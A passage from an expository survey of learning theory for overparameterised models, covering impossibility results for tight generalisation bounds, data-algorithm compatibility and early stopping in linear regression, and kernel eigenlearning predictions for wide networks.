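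*Parity functions* are an example. The inputs are random strings of d bits, and each function returns whether the number of ones in a particular set of positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a learner that outputs a parity function has a risk of either 0 or 1/2.

Suppose the strings have 20 bits, and a learner that prefers parities involving only the first ten bits sees ten examples. With probability about 29 per cent, the ten strings are varied enough that exactly one such parity fits them, whatever their labels. The learner outputs this parity, which has zero training error. Its risk is 0 if the true parity involves only the first ten bits, and 1/2 if the true parity involves any later bit.

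Now suppose the two cases are equally likely, and the true function is drawn at random within each. When exactly one preferred parity fits, the labels look like fair coin tosses in both cases, so neither the sample nor a full description of the learner helps to tell the cases apart. Any estimate is then wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. An error this large therefore has probability at least half of 29 per cent, or about 14 per cent. Gastpar and colleagues prove the same figure for every learner with a preference of this general kind, whenever there are fewer examples than bits.

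The effect is much stronger if we replace bits with numbers modulo 11 and use 11 labels. The sample then determines one preferred function about 90 per cent of the time. The learner nearly always succeeds if the true function is one it prefers, and otherwise it is wrong on 10 of every 11 new inputs. Gastpar and colleagues prove that for any estimate of the risk, there is a true function for which the estimate is off by at least 45 percentage points with a probability above 40 per cent, so no estimate can do much better than tossing a coin to choose between the two possible risks.

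The general theorem describes a trade-off. Suppose that no algorithm can learn the whole class from n examples, that a learner does well on some subset of it, and that samples labelled by functions in the subset often look like samples labelled by the rest. Then no estimate can be accurate for that learner across the whole class. The learner succeeds on the subset because it favours those functions, but the sample does not show whether the function that labelled it is one of them.

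One objection to the theorem is that parities are very different from photographs. Gastpar and colleagues answer that ordinary networks can represent parities and that some specially designed networks can provably learn suitable subsets of them with SGD, so the theorem applies to at least some networks.

### Stable learners have tight bounds

Gastpar and colleagues (2025) looked for the property of a learner that determines whether a guarantee can be tight. They fixed a family of distributions, drew one at random, and asked whether any estimate computed from the sample comes close to the learner's risk. The estimate may use everything about the learner and the family, but not which distribution was drawn.

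Certain learners that fit their samples perfectly have no such estimate. Consider about 2^n functions, any two of which agree on roughly half of all inputs, and a learner that outputs one of them whenever one fits its n examples. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong functions, so on average about one wrong function fits the whole sample along with the true one. When both fit, the sample gives no evidence of whether the learner chose correctly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that for some family of distributions labelled by these functions, every estimate is off by nearly 1/4 or more with probability at least 0.16. They also show that every class of large VC dimension d contains a set of functions for which estimates fail in a similar way on samples up to a small multiple of √d. The question is still open for sample sizes between √d and d.

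Learners of this kind are unstable, because one more example can make them switch to an almost unrelated function. Gastpar and colleagues prove that a learner has a tight bound if it is stable enough, meaning that removing several examples hardly changes its risk. The reason is that we can estimate the risk by setting some examples aside, training on the rest and measuring the error rate on those set aside. With 738 examples set aside, this error rate is within 5 percentage points of the trained function's risk with 95 per cent confidence, and stability ensures that training on the full sample would have given nearly the same risk. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies when deep networks that fit their data perfectly with small weights are stable.

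This kind of stability is a property of the learner on particular distributions, so it avoids the main weakness of uniform stability, whose constant must also hold for random labels. But someone has to show that it holds, and a practitioner who checks it by retraining on part of the data and testing on the rest has in effect used a validation set.

Gastpar and colleagues also relate tight bounds to how much the risk can still vary once the sample is fixed. If all the distributions that could plausibly have produced the sample give the learner about the same risk, the average of those risks is a good estimate, but if the risks differ widely, no single number is close to all of them. In the parity example, an ambiguous sample leaves risks of 0 and 1/2 equally likely, so the variance is 1/16. The criterion is general, but it nearly restates what a tight estimate is, and one still has to work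 out the variance for each learner and family.

### Learnable does not mean estimable

Gastpar and colleagues stress that the existence of tight bounds is not equivalent to learnability. An algorithm that always outputs the same function has a tight bound but learns nothing. Conversely, a family of distributions can have an accurate learner without having a tight bound for every algorithm.

A variation on the parity example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer is always "no", so a learner that always answers "no" is perfect. The inputs are strings that are random except that they have an even number of ones in some hidden set of positions. Another algorithm looks for a set of positions in which every training string has an even number of ones, and then answers "yes" to any string with an odd number there. It makes no training errors. If it has found the hidden set, it makes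 no errors on new strings either, but with any other set it is wrong half the time. When three sets fit the sample, the algorithm has picked the right one with probability 1/3, and no estimate based on the sample can show whether it did.

The difficulty here comes from not knowing the distribution of inputs. If we knew it, we could check any other algorithm by calculating how often its predictions disagree with those of an accurate learner. The difficulty is different for the trade-off theorem, which concerns families that no algorithm can learn as a whole.

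### How far the theorems reach

In their 2023 theorems, Gastpar and colleagues call a class and a family of distributions together "overparameterised" if no algorithm reliably reaches a low risk from n examples when the distribution is drawn at random from the family. They show that a class with a VC dimension well above n is overparameterised with at least one family, the one containing every possible labelling of a shattered set. Nearly all of those labellings are as patternless as the random labels that Zhang and colleagues gave to CIFAR-10.

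"Tight" likewise means tight across the whole family, so the theorems do not rule out a bound that is tight for SGD on photographs with their true labels. Such a bound is trivial to find if the family is narrow enough. If a learner's risk is below 5 per cent on every distribution in the family, then a constant estimate of 2.5 per cent is never off by more than 2.5 points. This estimate is accurate, but it assumes the low risk that we wanted to explain.

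Gastpar and colleagues concede that others may interpret their results differently. Readers may doubt that the paper's definition of overparameterisation fits the cases that matter in practice, or that published bounds are as independent of the data and the algorithm as the theorems require. They may also argue that tightness across a family does not matter, because it is easy to check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained network. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is still unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks, and cite evidence on both sides.

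Gastpar and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models to state which distributions it is meant for, or which assumptions about the algorithm make it tight. In their view, the non-vacuous PAC-Bayesian bounds that Dziugaite and Roy computed for MNIST in 2017 depend on an unstated assumption, for instance that on such data SGD usually finds a flat region of low loss near its starting point. Stating the assumption lets others test whether it is true.

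These impossibility results do not apply to bounds that depend on both the distribution and the algorithm, such as the information-theoretic ones. But Gastpar and colleagues find that when such bounds are tight enough to be useful, they do not show which properties of the data and the algorithm made learning succeed, so they offer little more than a validation set would.

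## How is learnability defined for one distribution and one algorithm together?

An experiment on CIFAR-10 involves one distribution of images and one training set, but a theorem in learning theory usually covers a set of distributions and every sample they could produce. In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) attributed much of the confusion about overparameterised networks to this mismatch and proposed studying single problem instances.

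### Single problem instances

Low complexity or stability guarantees a small generalisation gap, but neither is always necessary, because lower bounds such as the no-free-lunch theorem concern only particular hard distributions. Once we fix a predictor, its risk depends only on the data distribution, and its gap only on the distribution and the sample. Neither depends on what the learner would have done with another sample. For example, a program could output the correct rectangle for medium build when it receives one particular list of 480 men, and nonsense when it receives any other list. This program would be extremely unstable, yet on that list its risk and gap would both be zero. Large weights do not rule out success either, because a linear model can put a huge weight on a coordinate that is zero in every input without changing any prediction.

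Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore posed the open problem of characterising the risk or the gap using only properties of the predictor, the distribution and the sample. A definition of learnability that fixed all three would be too easy to satisfy, because the program with the list would count as a successful learner. A useful definition has to fix the distribution and the algorithm but let the sample vary.

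### Data-algorithm compatibility

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, proposed such a definition. They consider an algorithm that trains in steps, and write θₙ⁽ᵗ⁾ for its parameters after t steps on n examples. R is their excess risk over the best possible parameters. A distribution D and an algorithm A have **data-algorithm compatibility** if there are non-empty sets of steps Tₙ, one for each sample size, such that

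sup R(θₙ⁽ᵗ⁾) over all t in Tₙ → 0 in probability as n → ∞.

In other words, for any tolerance, the probability that the worst predictor in Tₙ exceeds it goes to zero as the sample grows. This probability is over both the draw of the sample and any randomness in training. Tₙ may depend on D, A and n, but not on the particular sample.

The distribution may change with the sample size n. Otherwise, a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters would stop being overparameterised once n was large enough. The alternative is to allow infinitely many parameters.

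Xu and colleagues define compatibility with a set of steps because nobody can find the single best step exactly. In practice, people stop training when the error on a validation set is lowest, and that error is a noisy measurement. If only one step gave a good predictor, stopping slightly too early or too late would give a bad one. A wide range of good steps makes small mistakes harmless. The definition allows Tₙ to contain a single step, however, so a theorem also has to show how wide the range is.

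### How overfitting can be benign

Xu and colleagues tested their definition on linear regression, where a theory of the end of training already existed. The label is y = x·θ* + noise, the loss is squared error, and the noise has variance σ². Inputs vary more in some directions than in others. We can choose perpendicular directions in which the coordinates are uncorrelated and list their variances in decreasing order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. These are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the list is its *spectrum*. The excess risk of weights θ is then

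λ₁(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₂*)² + …,

so an error in a direction of low variance does little harm.

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest-norm perfect fit, which reproduces all the noise in the training labels. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined when the excess risk of this fit still goes to zero, a phenomenon they called **benign overfitting**.

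Suppose there are 1,000 examples, one important direction with variance 1, and a million unimportant directions with variance 0.0001 each. In the unimportant directions, each training input has a squared length of about 100, and different inputs are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding a small multiple of that input to the weights, with little effect on its predictions for other inputs. On a new input, the 1,000 small additions contribute a random error with a variance of about σ²/1,000. Estimating the weight in the important direction adds about the same amount of variance, as in ordinary regression.

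The unimportant directions also absorb some of the signal, which makes the important weight about 9 per cent too small. So although there must be many of these directions, their total variance must be small compared with n.

Bartlett and colleagues made this precise with two *effective ranks*, which measure how many directions remain after the first k, counting a direction for less if its variance is small compared with the others:

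rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If p equal variances remain, both ranks equal p. Let k₀ be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. The first k₀ directions are the important ones, and the rest can hide noise. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if k₀ is below a certain fraction of n, fitting the noise adds an expected excess risk of

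σ² (k₀/n + n/R_k₀),

up to constant factors. In the example, k₀ is 1 and R₁ is a million, so the formula gives 0.002σ², in agreement with the direct calculation. If k₀ is above that fraction of n, the excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Overfitting is benign when r₀/n, k₀/n and n/R_k₀ all go to zero.

Few fixed spectra meet these conditions when there are infinitely many directions. Among spectra of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 do, so the variances must decay just fast enough to have a finite sum. Benign overfitting is more common in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than n. Even a rapidly decaying spectrum meets the conditions there if a small variance is added in every direction, neither too large in total nor exponentially small.

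The result also depends on how the learner measures the size of the weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory from the usual Euclidean length to other norms and finds that, for some of them, the results can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

### Stopping before the noise arrives

Xu and colleagues examined the whole path of gradient descent, not only its end. Their theorem uses k₀, r₀ and a further count, k₁, with c₁ a constant:

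k₁ = the smallest k for which λₖ₊₁ ≤ c₁(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)/n.

k₁ is often much smaller than k₀ because its definition compares the next variance with the sum of all the variances, rather than only those that remain. The step size η must be at most a constant divided by the total variance.

| | Benign overfitting | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| k₀ | Grows more slowly than n | At most proportional to n |
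| R_k₀ | Grows faster than n | No condition |
| k₁ | No separate condition | Grows more slowly than n |
| r₀ | Grows more slowly than n | Grows more slowly than n |
| Steps with vanishing excess risk | All steps well beyond 1/η | Steps well beyond 1/η and well short of n/η |

If the spectrum is fixed and has a finite sum, the conditions on k₁ and r₀ hold automatically, so only the condition on k₀ remains.

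For the spectrum λₖ = 1/k², the variances add up to π²/6, so r₀ is about 1.64. Since rₖ is roughly k, k₀ grows in proportion to n, while k₁ grows like √n. With 10,000 examples and all constants set to 1, k₀ is about 10,000 and k₁ is 77. Overfitting is not benign here, because there are too few directions to spread the noise across. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) calculated that for spectra of the form 1/k^α, the excess risk of the smallest perfect fit approaches (α − 1)σ², or σ² when α = 2. They call such overfitting "tempered" because the excess risk neither disappears nor grows without limit.

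According to the theorem, gradient descent still succeeds on this spectrum if it stops early. The proof does not quite establish this, because it requires k₀ to be at most a small fraction of n, and with the constants it takes from Bartlett and colleagues, k₀ is at least about n. A later bound by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, does cover this case. For the spectrum 1/k², it limits the excess risk after t steps, up to constant factors, to

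‖θ*‖²/(ηt) + σ²√(ηt)/n.

The first term is the signal gradient descent has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has already fitted. After t steps, gradient descent has learned a fraction of roughly 1 − e^(−ηtλ) of the weight in a direction with variance λ. Suppose there are a million examples and training stops when ηt reaches 10,000. Gradient descent has then learned the tenth direction almost completely, the hundredth to about 63 per cent and the thousandth to about 1 per cent. It has learned about 100 directions, so the noise term is about 100σ²/1,000,000.

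The two terms balance when ηt is n^(2/3). The excess risk then falls as n^(−2/3), the best rate any method can guarantee over problems of this kind. The exact stopping time matters little, since the bound goes to zero whenever ηt grows without limit but more slowly than n². The noise term reaches the order of σ² only when ηt approaches n², as at the end of training.

The contrast is greater for λₖ = 2^(−k). Here rₖ is always 2, and by a criterion in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023), the harm from fitting the noise grows without limit. But Wu and colleagues show that gradient descent with the same stopping time, ηt = n^(2/3), still has excess risk of at most order n^(−2/3).

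### The same data with another algorithm

Compatibility depends on both the distribution and the algorithm, so changing the algorithm can change the outcome on the same data. Wu and colleagues compared full-batch gradient descent with a version of SGD that uses each example once. They constructed a sequence of regression problems on which gradient descent has an excess risk of at least order n^(−0.2), no matter when it stops, whereas SGD achieves order (log n)/n. Reducing n^(−0.2) tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data. On these problems, a slowly decaying tail of the spectrum, the same feature that makes overfitting benign, prevents gradient descent from learning the important direction quickly. If the spectrum decays fast and without large jumps, gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than SGD.

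Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, also helps avoid fitting noise, much as early stopping does. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) shows that, averaged over true weights with no preferred direction, the risk of the best early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of the best ridge penalty. Wu and colleagues found that gradient descent can match ridge regression up to a constant factor on every problem in their setting, and is far better on some. Constant factors can still matter. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that an optimal penalty comes close to the best possible risk in some cases where optimal early stopping cannot.

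### Early stopping in neural networks

To see whether a similar pattern appears outside linear regression, Xu and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, corrupting some training labels at random and leaving the test labels clean. They trained it for 300 passes through the data using SGD without momentum or weight decay.

| Corrupted training labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
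|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest test error during training | 1.07% | 1.75% | 2.88% | 2.71% |
| Test error at the end | 1.13% | 10.16% | 19.90% | 42.95% |

With 20 per cent noise, the final network made almost seven times as many errors as the best one during training, but with clean labels, stopping early made almost no difference. The lowest errors are slightly too low because finding them requires the test labels, but that cannot explain a difference of 17 points.

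Mallinar and colleagues trained a large network to fit noisy labels perfectly on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. As the training set grew, the network's test error levelled off above the best possible value, so the overfitting was tempered rather than benign.

More recent experiments suggest that the benefit of early stopping depends on the network. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. As the smaller and shallower networks memorised the cars, their test error on cats and dogs eventually rose. The larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after memorising every car, and further training did little harm. The same pattern appeared when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead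 of cars, and under several other training procedures. The MNIST result therefore does not show that networks in general must stop early when labels are noisy.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also found an exact boundary for a simpler model, a kernel machine learning a linear rule when a fraction ε of the labels is random. The kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁, which learns the rule, and a non-linear part of strength μ⋆, which supplies the capacity to memorise. In the limit where the number of examples and the number of coordinates grow in proportion, early stopping helps exactly when

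μ₁/μ⋆ > [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

For 20 per cent random labels, the threshold is about 0.83. A kernel at the threshold performs best at the end of training, and no other kernel in the family beats that performance at any stopping time. On the other side of the threshold, training to the end can worsen performance only slightly, by a few tenths of a percentage point in one plotted case. How a deep network might reach a similarly favourable balance is still unknown.

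### Four notions side by side

| Notion | Fixed in advance | Must hold for | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC learning | A hypothesis class; the theorist may choose any learner | Every allowed distribution | Any chosen accuracy and confidence, with a sample size that does not depend on the distribution |
| Universal learning | A hypothesis class; the theorist may choose any learner | Every realisable distribution | Expected risk falls at a stated rate, with constants that may depend on the distribution |
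| Benign overfitting | A distribution, or one for each n, and a rule that interpolates | Nearly all samples from that distribution | Excess risk goes to zero although the rule fits the noise |
| Compatibility | A distribution, or one for each n, and a training algorithm | Nearly all samples, and every step in Tₙ | Excess risk goes to zero throughout Tₙ |

In linear regression, compatibility is a weaker condition than benign overfitting because it allows training to stop early. PAC learnability requires only that some algorithm succeed, whereas compatibility is defined for a particular algorithm and may fail even if another would succeed, so it is not simply a weaker form of PAC learnability.

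### Does compatibility only restate success?

The definition is asymptotic and contains no accuracy, confidence or sample size. A distribution and an algorithm could be compatible even if the excess risk stayed high for the first billion examples. The theorems are more informative than the definition here. Xu and colleagues bound the excess risk at every step for a finite sample. For a fixed confidence, the simplest form of the bound is a constant times

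‖θ*‖² (1/(ηt) + λ₁√(r₀/n)) + σ² (k₁/n + (ηtS/n)²),

where S is the total variance and r₀ is between 1 and n. But the constant is unspecified, so the bound shows how the excess risk scales without telling a practitioner how many examples to collect.

More seriously, an algorithm can satisfy the definition without learning anything. Consider a program that ignores its sample and outputs the million rectangles of the medium-build example in a fixed order. Whichever rectangle is correct, the program outputs it at some step. If Tₙ contains only that step, the excess risk is zero, so the program is compatible with every population that one of these rectangles labels correctly. Choosing the step requires either knowing the answer or using a validation set, in which case all the learning comes from the validation set.

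Gradient descent on the spectrum 1/k² is different, because one can choose the stopping time ηt = n^(2/3) without knowing the direction of θ*. The spectral conditions also involve only the inputs and can be stated before training. With unlabelled data and an estimate of the spectrum, one could predict that training to the end will do lasting harm if the variances fall like 1/k², but no harm in the limit if they fall like 1/(k ln²(k + 1)). This prediction could turn out to be wrong, so it does more than restate the result.

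The conditions are less useful for deciding whether early stopping works at all. Xu and colleagues conjectured that their condition on k₀ could not be dropped in general, but early stopping still succeeds for the spectrum 2^(−k), which violates it. The bound of Wu and colleagues implies that stopping at ηt = √n gives an excess risk of order 1/√n for *every* spectrum, as long as the total variance, the length of θ* and the noise stay bounded. Xu and colleagues assume bounds of this kind, so in their setting the spectrum determines how fast the excess risk falls and how late one can stop, but not whether compatibility holds. They also note that in 2007 Yuan Yao, Lorenzo Rosasco and Andrea Caponnetto had obtained a range of good stopping times reaching to about √n, under somewhat different assumptions.

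Compatibility does not distinguish true labels from random ones either. If the labels are pure noise, the best weights are zero and early-stopped gradient descent approaches them, so the excess risk vanishes even though the labels cannot be predicted from the inputs. Explaining a low risk also requires explaining why some setting of the parameters predicts well, which is a question about approximation error.

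Extending the spectral conditions to deep networks is difficult, and Bartlett and colleagues leave it as an open problem. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, but the theorem does not apply even then, because it assumes that the inputs are linear transformations of independent coordinates.

Later work also analyses the whole path of training. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) bounds the largest generalisation gap along the path, much as compatibility controls the worst predictor in Tₙ. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) bounds the gap by the size of the loss gradients along the path, and reports that the bound correlates well with the true gap of a neural network. Because it depends on these gradients, the bound can be computed only after training,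 whereas a condition on the spectrum can be checked beforehand.

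## Can theory predict how well a given learner will do on given data?

For linear regression, the spectrum of the inputs limits how fast the excess risk of gradient descent falls, but the bounds on the risk contain unknown constants. For kernel regression, physicists and statisticians have derived formulas for the average error itself, given the target function, input distribution and sample size. Very wide neural networks can train like kernel methods, so the formulas also apply to some networks.

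### From a wide network to a kernel

Kernel machines predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, where the *kernel* K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on a possibly infinite list of features ψ(x), where K(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′), with a penalty of strength δ (the *ridge*). As the ridge goes to zero, the solution approaches the smallest-norm perfect fit, if the features are rich enough to fit the sample.

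To get a kernel from a neural network, we approximate the network's output near its starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how quickly the output changes with each parameter. In this approximation, these numbers are fixed features of the input, and the small Inception network would have 1,649,402 of them. The kernel they define, ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), is the **neural tangent kernel** (NTK). If we train the approximate network on squared error with small steps, it converges to kernel regression with the NTK, apart from a correction for the network's initial output.

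In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that the approximation becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide, if the weights are scaled in a standard way. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the output is a sum over m hidden units, divided by √m. Changing one unit's weight then changes the output at a rate of about 1/√m. If all m weights move by 1/√m in helpful directions, the output changes by about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. With a million units, each weight needs to move only about a thousandth, so the features hardly change during training.

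### How much of each function a learner recovers

For a given input distribution, a kernel has *eigenfunctions* φ₁, φ₂, … with *eigenvalues* λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. The eigenfunctions correspond to the perpendicular directions in linear regression, and the eigenvalues to the variances along them, but the directions are now in feature space. The eigenfunctions are orthogonal (the product of any two averages zero over the inputs) and have a mean square of 1. We can write a target function as v₁φ₁ + v₂φ₂ + …. For example, when inputs are spread evenly on a circle, the eigenfunctions of the NTK are waves, and slow waves generally have larger eigenvalues than fast ones.

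Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, gave each target a score, which they called its *learnability*. Take a target with a mean square of 1, train on n examples of it, and average the product of the target and the prediction over all inputs. The learnability is the average of this number over training samples. For an eigenfunction φᵢ it lies between 0 and 1, and the formula is

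Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ).

On average, the learner recovers a fraction Lᵢ of the coefficient vᵢ. The constant κ is the same for all eigenfunctions, and it is the one positive number that satisfies

n = L₁ + L₂ + … + δ/κ.

The right-hand side falls steadily as κ rises, so a computer can find κ by trial and error. Adding data lowers κ. The learner recovers most of an eigenfunction if its eigenvalue is well above κ, half if the eigenvalue equals κ, and almost none if the eigenvalue is far below κ.

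With zero ridge, the scores add up to exactly n. Simon and colleagues proved this conservation law for every training sample that the kernel can fit perfectly, and for any complete set of orthogonal target functions. The law holds because kernel regression predicts by projecting the target onto an n-dimensional space, with one dimension for each training example. The sum of the scores is the trace of this projection, and the trace of any projection equals the dimension of the space it projects onto. With a positive ridge, the sum is less than n.

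Raising one eigenvalue can therefore improve the score of its eigenfunction only by lowering the scores of the others. AIhub's article on this work, *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021), describes this as a zero-sum competition. The law is a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem, since it averages over a basis of functions rather than over every possible labelling. No kernel is good for all targets, and a good kernel for a task gives high scores to the functions that make up the task's target.

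### One learner, two targets

Suppose that a kernel has 10 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001, and that we train on 100 examples with zero ridge. Then κ must satisfy

100 = 10/(1 + κ) + 1,000 × 0.001/(0.001 + κ),

which gives κ ≈ 0.0101. The scores are about 0.99 for the first group and 0.09 for the second, and they add up to 9.9 + 90.1 = 100.

The expected squared error on new examples follows from the scores. If the labels contain noise with variance σ², it is

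E₀ × [(1 − L₁)²v₁² + (1 − L₂)²v₂² + … + σ²], where E₀ = n/(n − L₁² − L₂² − …).

Here E₀ is about 1.22. Without noise, the learner's error is about 0.0001 if the target is one of the first 10 eigenfunctions and about 1.01 if it is one of the other 1,000, although it fits the training sample perfectly in both cases. The second error is slightly higher than the error of 1 from always predicting zero, because the learner wrongly fits part of the target with eigenfunctions that have larger eigenvalues.

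Bounds based on VC dimension and uniform stability are the same for true and random labels, but this formula predicts different errors for the two. If each label is a coin toss between +1 and −1, the labels are pure noise with a variance of 1, and the formula predicts an error of 1.22.

More data raise the scores of the second group, but they can also make the learner more sensitive to noise.

| Examples | Score, eigenvalue 1 | Score, eigenvalue 0.001 | Error on a noiseless target with eigenvalue 0.001 | Factor multiplying the noise (E₀) |
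|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 101 |

With 100 examples, fitting the noise adds only 0.22σ² to the error, close to the 0.2σ² that the formula for benign overfitting gives if we ignore its constants. With 1,000 examples, there are only slightly more eigenfunctions than data points, and the noise factor reaches its double-descent peak, which a suitable ridge penalty removes.

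The conservation law is a theorem, but the formulas for κ, the scores and the error are approximations. They assume that replacing the eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian features doesn't change the average error. Similar formulas go back to Peter Sollich's work in 2001, and several groups have since derived them by different methods.

### How well the formulas match trained networks

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on NTK regression and on finite networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. The targets were eigenfunctions on a circle, a sphere and the corners of a hypercube, and two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predicted scores and errors closely matched the measurements for both kinds of learner. In one experiment that varied the network width, the predictions remained informative down to 50 units.

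These tests favoured the theory in some ways. The networks were fully connected and trained on squared error, and the experimenters subtracted each network's initial output from its predictions. Higher learning rates sped up training but tended to worsen the match with the theory. For the image problems, the experimenters had to estimate the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from about 10,000 labelled images, which takes roughly as much computation as running kernel regression once.

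The formulas also help explain a 2020 finding about larger networks by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues. Networks stopped after the same number of steps perform about equally well on training sets of different sizes, unless a set is so small that the network has already fitted it. Early stopping acts much like a ridge. Early in training, κ is close to 1/τ, where τ is the training time, so extra examples leave κ almost unchanged and do not help. Late in training, κ is close to κ₀, its value at zero ridge. Simon and colleagues reproduced the pattern with kernel regression on MNIST, and the error curves looked much like those of a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10.

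### Predictions from raw data

Using these formulas normally requires computing the eigenfunctions numerically. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, found a shortcut for kernels that do not change when both inputs are rotated together, such as the NTK of a fully connected network. They start from the variances γ₁, γ₂, … of the inputs along their principal directions and approximate the eigenfunctions by *Hermite polynomials*, which are orthogonal for Gaussian data. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is a product of the variances of the coordinates in its leading term, multiplied by a number c that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

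Suppose two principal coordinates have variances 0.1 and 0.01. The eigenvalues are then 0.1c₁ and 0.01c₁ for the coordinates, and 0.001c₂ for their product. The learner therefore needs more data to learn the product than to learn either coordinate, unless c₂ is much larger than c₁.

Karkada and colleagues proved that the approximation becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. The method also predicted learning curves well on ImageNet, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on CIFAR-5m (a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), even though photographs are not Gaussian. It needed only the covariance of the inputs and an estimate of the target's polynomial coefficients from labelled examples. The approximation fails if the kernel is too narrow and, for some kernels, if the data vary in too few directions. It also worked less well on MNIST and on tables of measurements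 than on more complex images, whose coordinates look more Gaussian.

### What a fixed kernel misses

A kernel's features stay fixed during training, but those of most practical networks change. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make a network infinitely wide. If the output is scaled by 1/√m, where m is the width, the weights barely move. In this *lazy* regime, the NTK describes training. If the output is scaled by 1/m, each weight has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1. In this *rich* regime, the network adapts its features to the data.

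The scale of the output has a similar effect at finite width. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. The units' weights turned towards the directions that the smaller network used when the output multiplier was small, but hardly moved when it was large, even though the loss still fell.

A learner with fixed features can need far more data than one that learns its features. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 independent coordinates with the same distribution, and the target is the product of two of them. There are 499,500 such pairs. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all coordinates alike, so every product has the same score, and the conservation law limits that score to at most n/499,500 for n examples. A score of 0.9 therefore takes at least about 450,000 examples. A similar argument shows that such kernels need exponentially many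 examples to learn the parity of all their input bits. A network that learns which directions matter can avoid treating them all alike, and for some targets such networks provably need fewer examples than kernel methods.

A different architecture can also help without any feature learning, because it has a different NTK. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks, which process small patches of an image, can avoid the curse of dimensionality if the target depends on small patches. The curse of dimensionality is the explosive growth in the data needed as inputs gain coordinates.

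The kernel theory is still partly right about networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained such networks on polynomial targets and found that the training time to reach a low error was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ was the predicted kernel eigenvalue. The eigenvalues therefore predicted the order in which the networks learned the polynomials, even though the NTK did not describe their training.

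### The case for average-case prediction

Simon and colleagues regard the kernel results as part of an emerging theory that they call *learning mechanics*, by analogy with physics. It would describe coarse quantities such as test loss and emphasise "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". They argue that classical guarantees work best for simple, convex models with few parameters, whereas neural networks generalise better than those guarantees can explain. Researchers can also record every weight and gradient during training, which makes approximations easy to test.

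Simon and colleagues do not think that statistical learning theory is mistaken. In their account, its question is how a method can represent rich functions, control complexity and remain computationally efficient. The modern answer is that deep learning has an implicit bias towards simple functions, and that having many parameters makes optimisation easy. They accept both points but object that neither explains how training produces the bias. They expect the full answer to depend on particular properties of neural networks and natural data, which a distribution-free theorem leaves out.

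*Quick paper review*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena that experimenters already knew about. It grants one practical success, rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as networks grow, but notes that experiments or toy models can also produce these rules.

Correctly predicting a *scaling law* would help answer this objection. A scaling law describes how, within a family of architectures, test loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. Another post, *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, argues that predicting the exponent would be a demanding test because it depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet predicts these exponents reliably across realistic settings.

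### Predicting a scaling law from text

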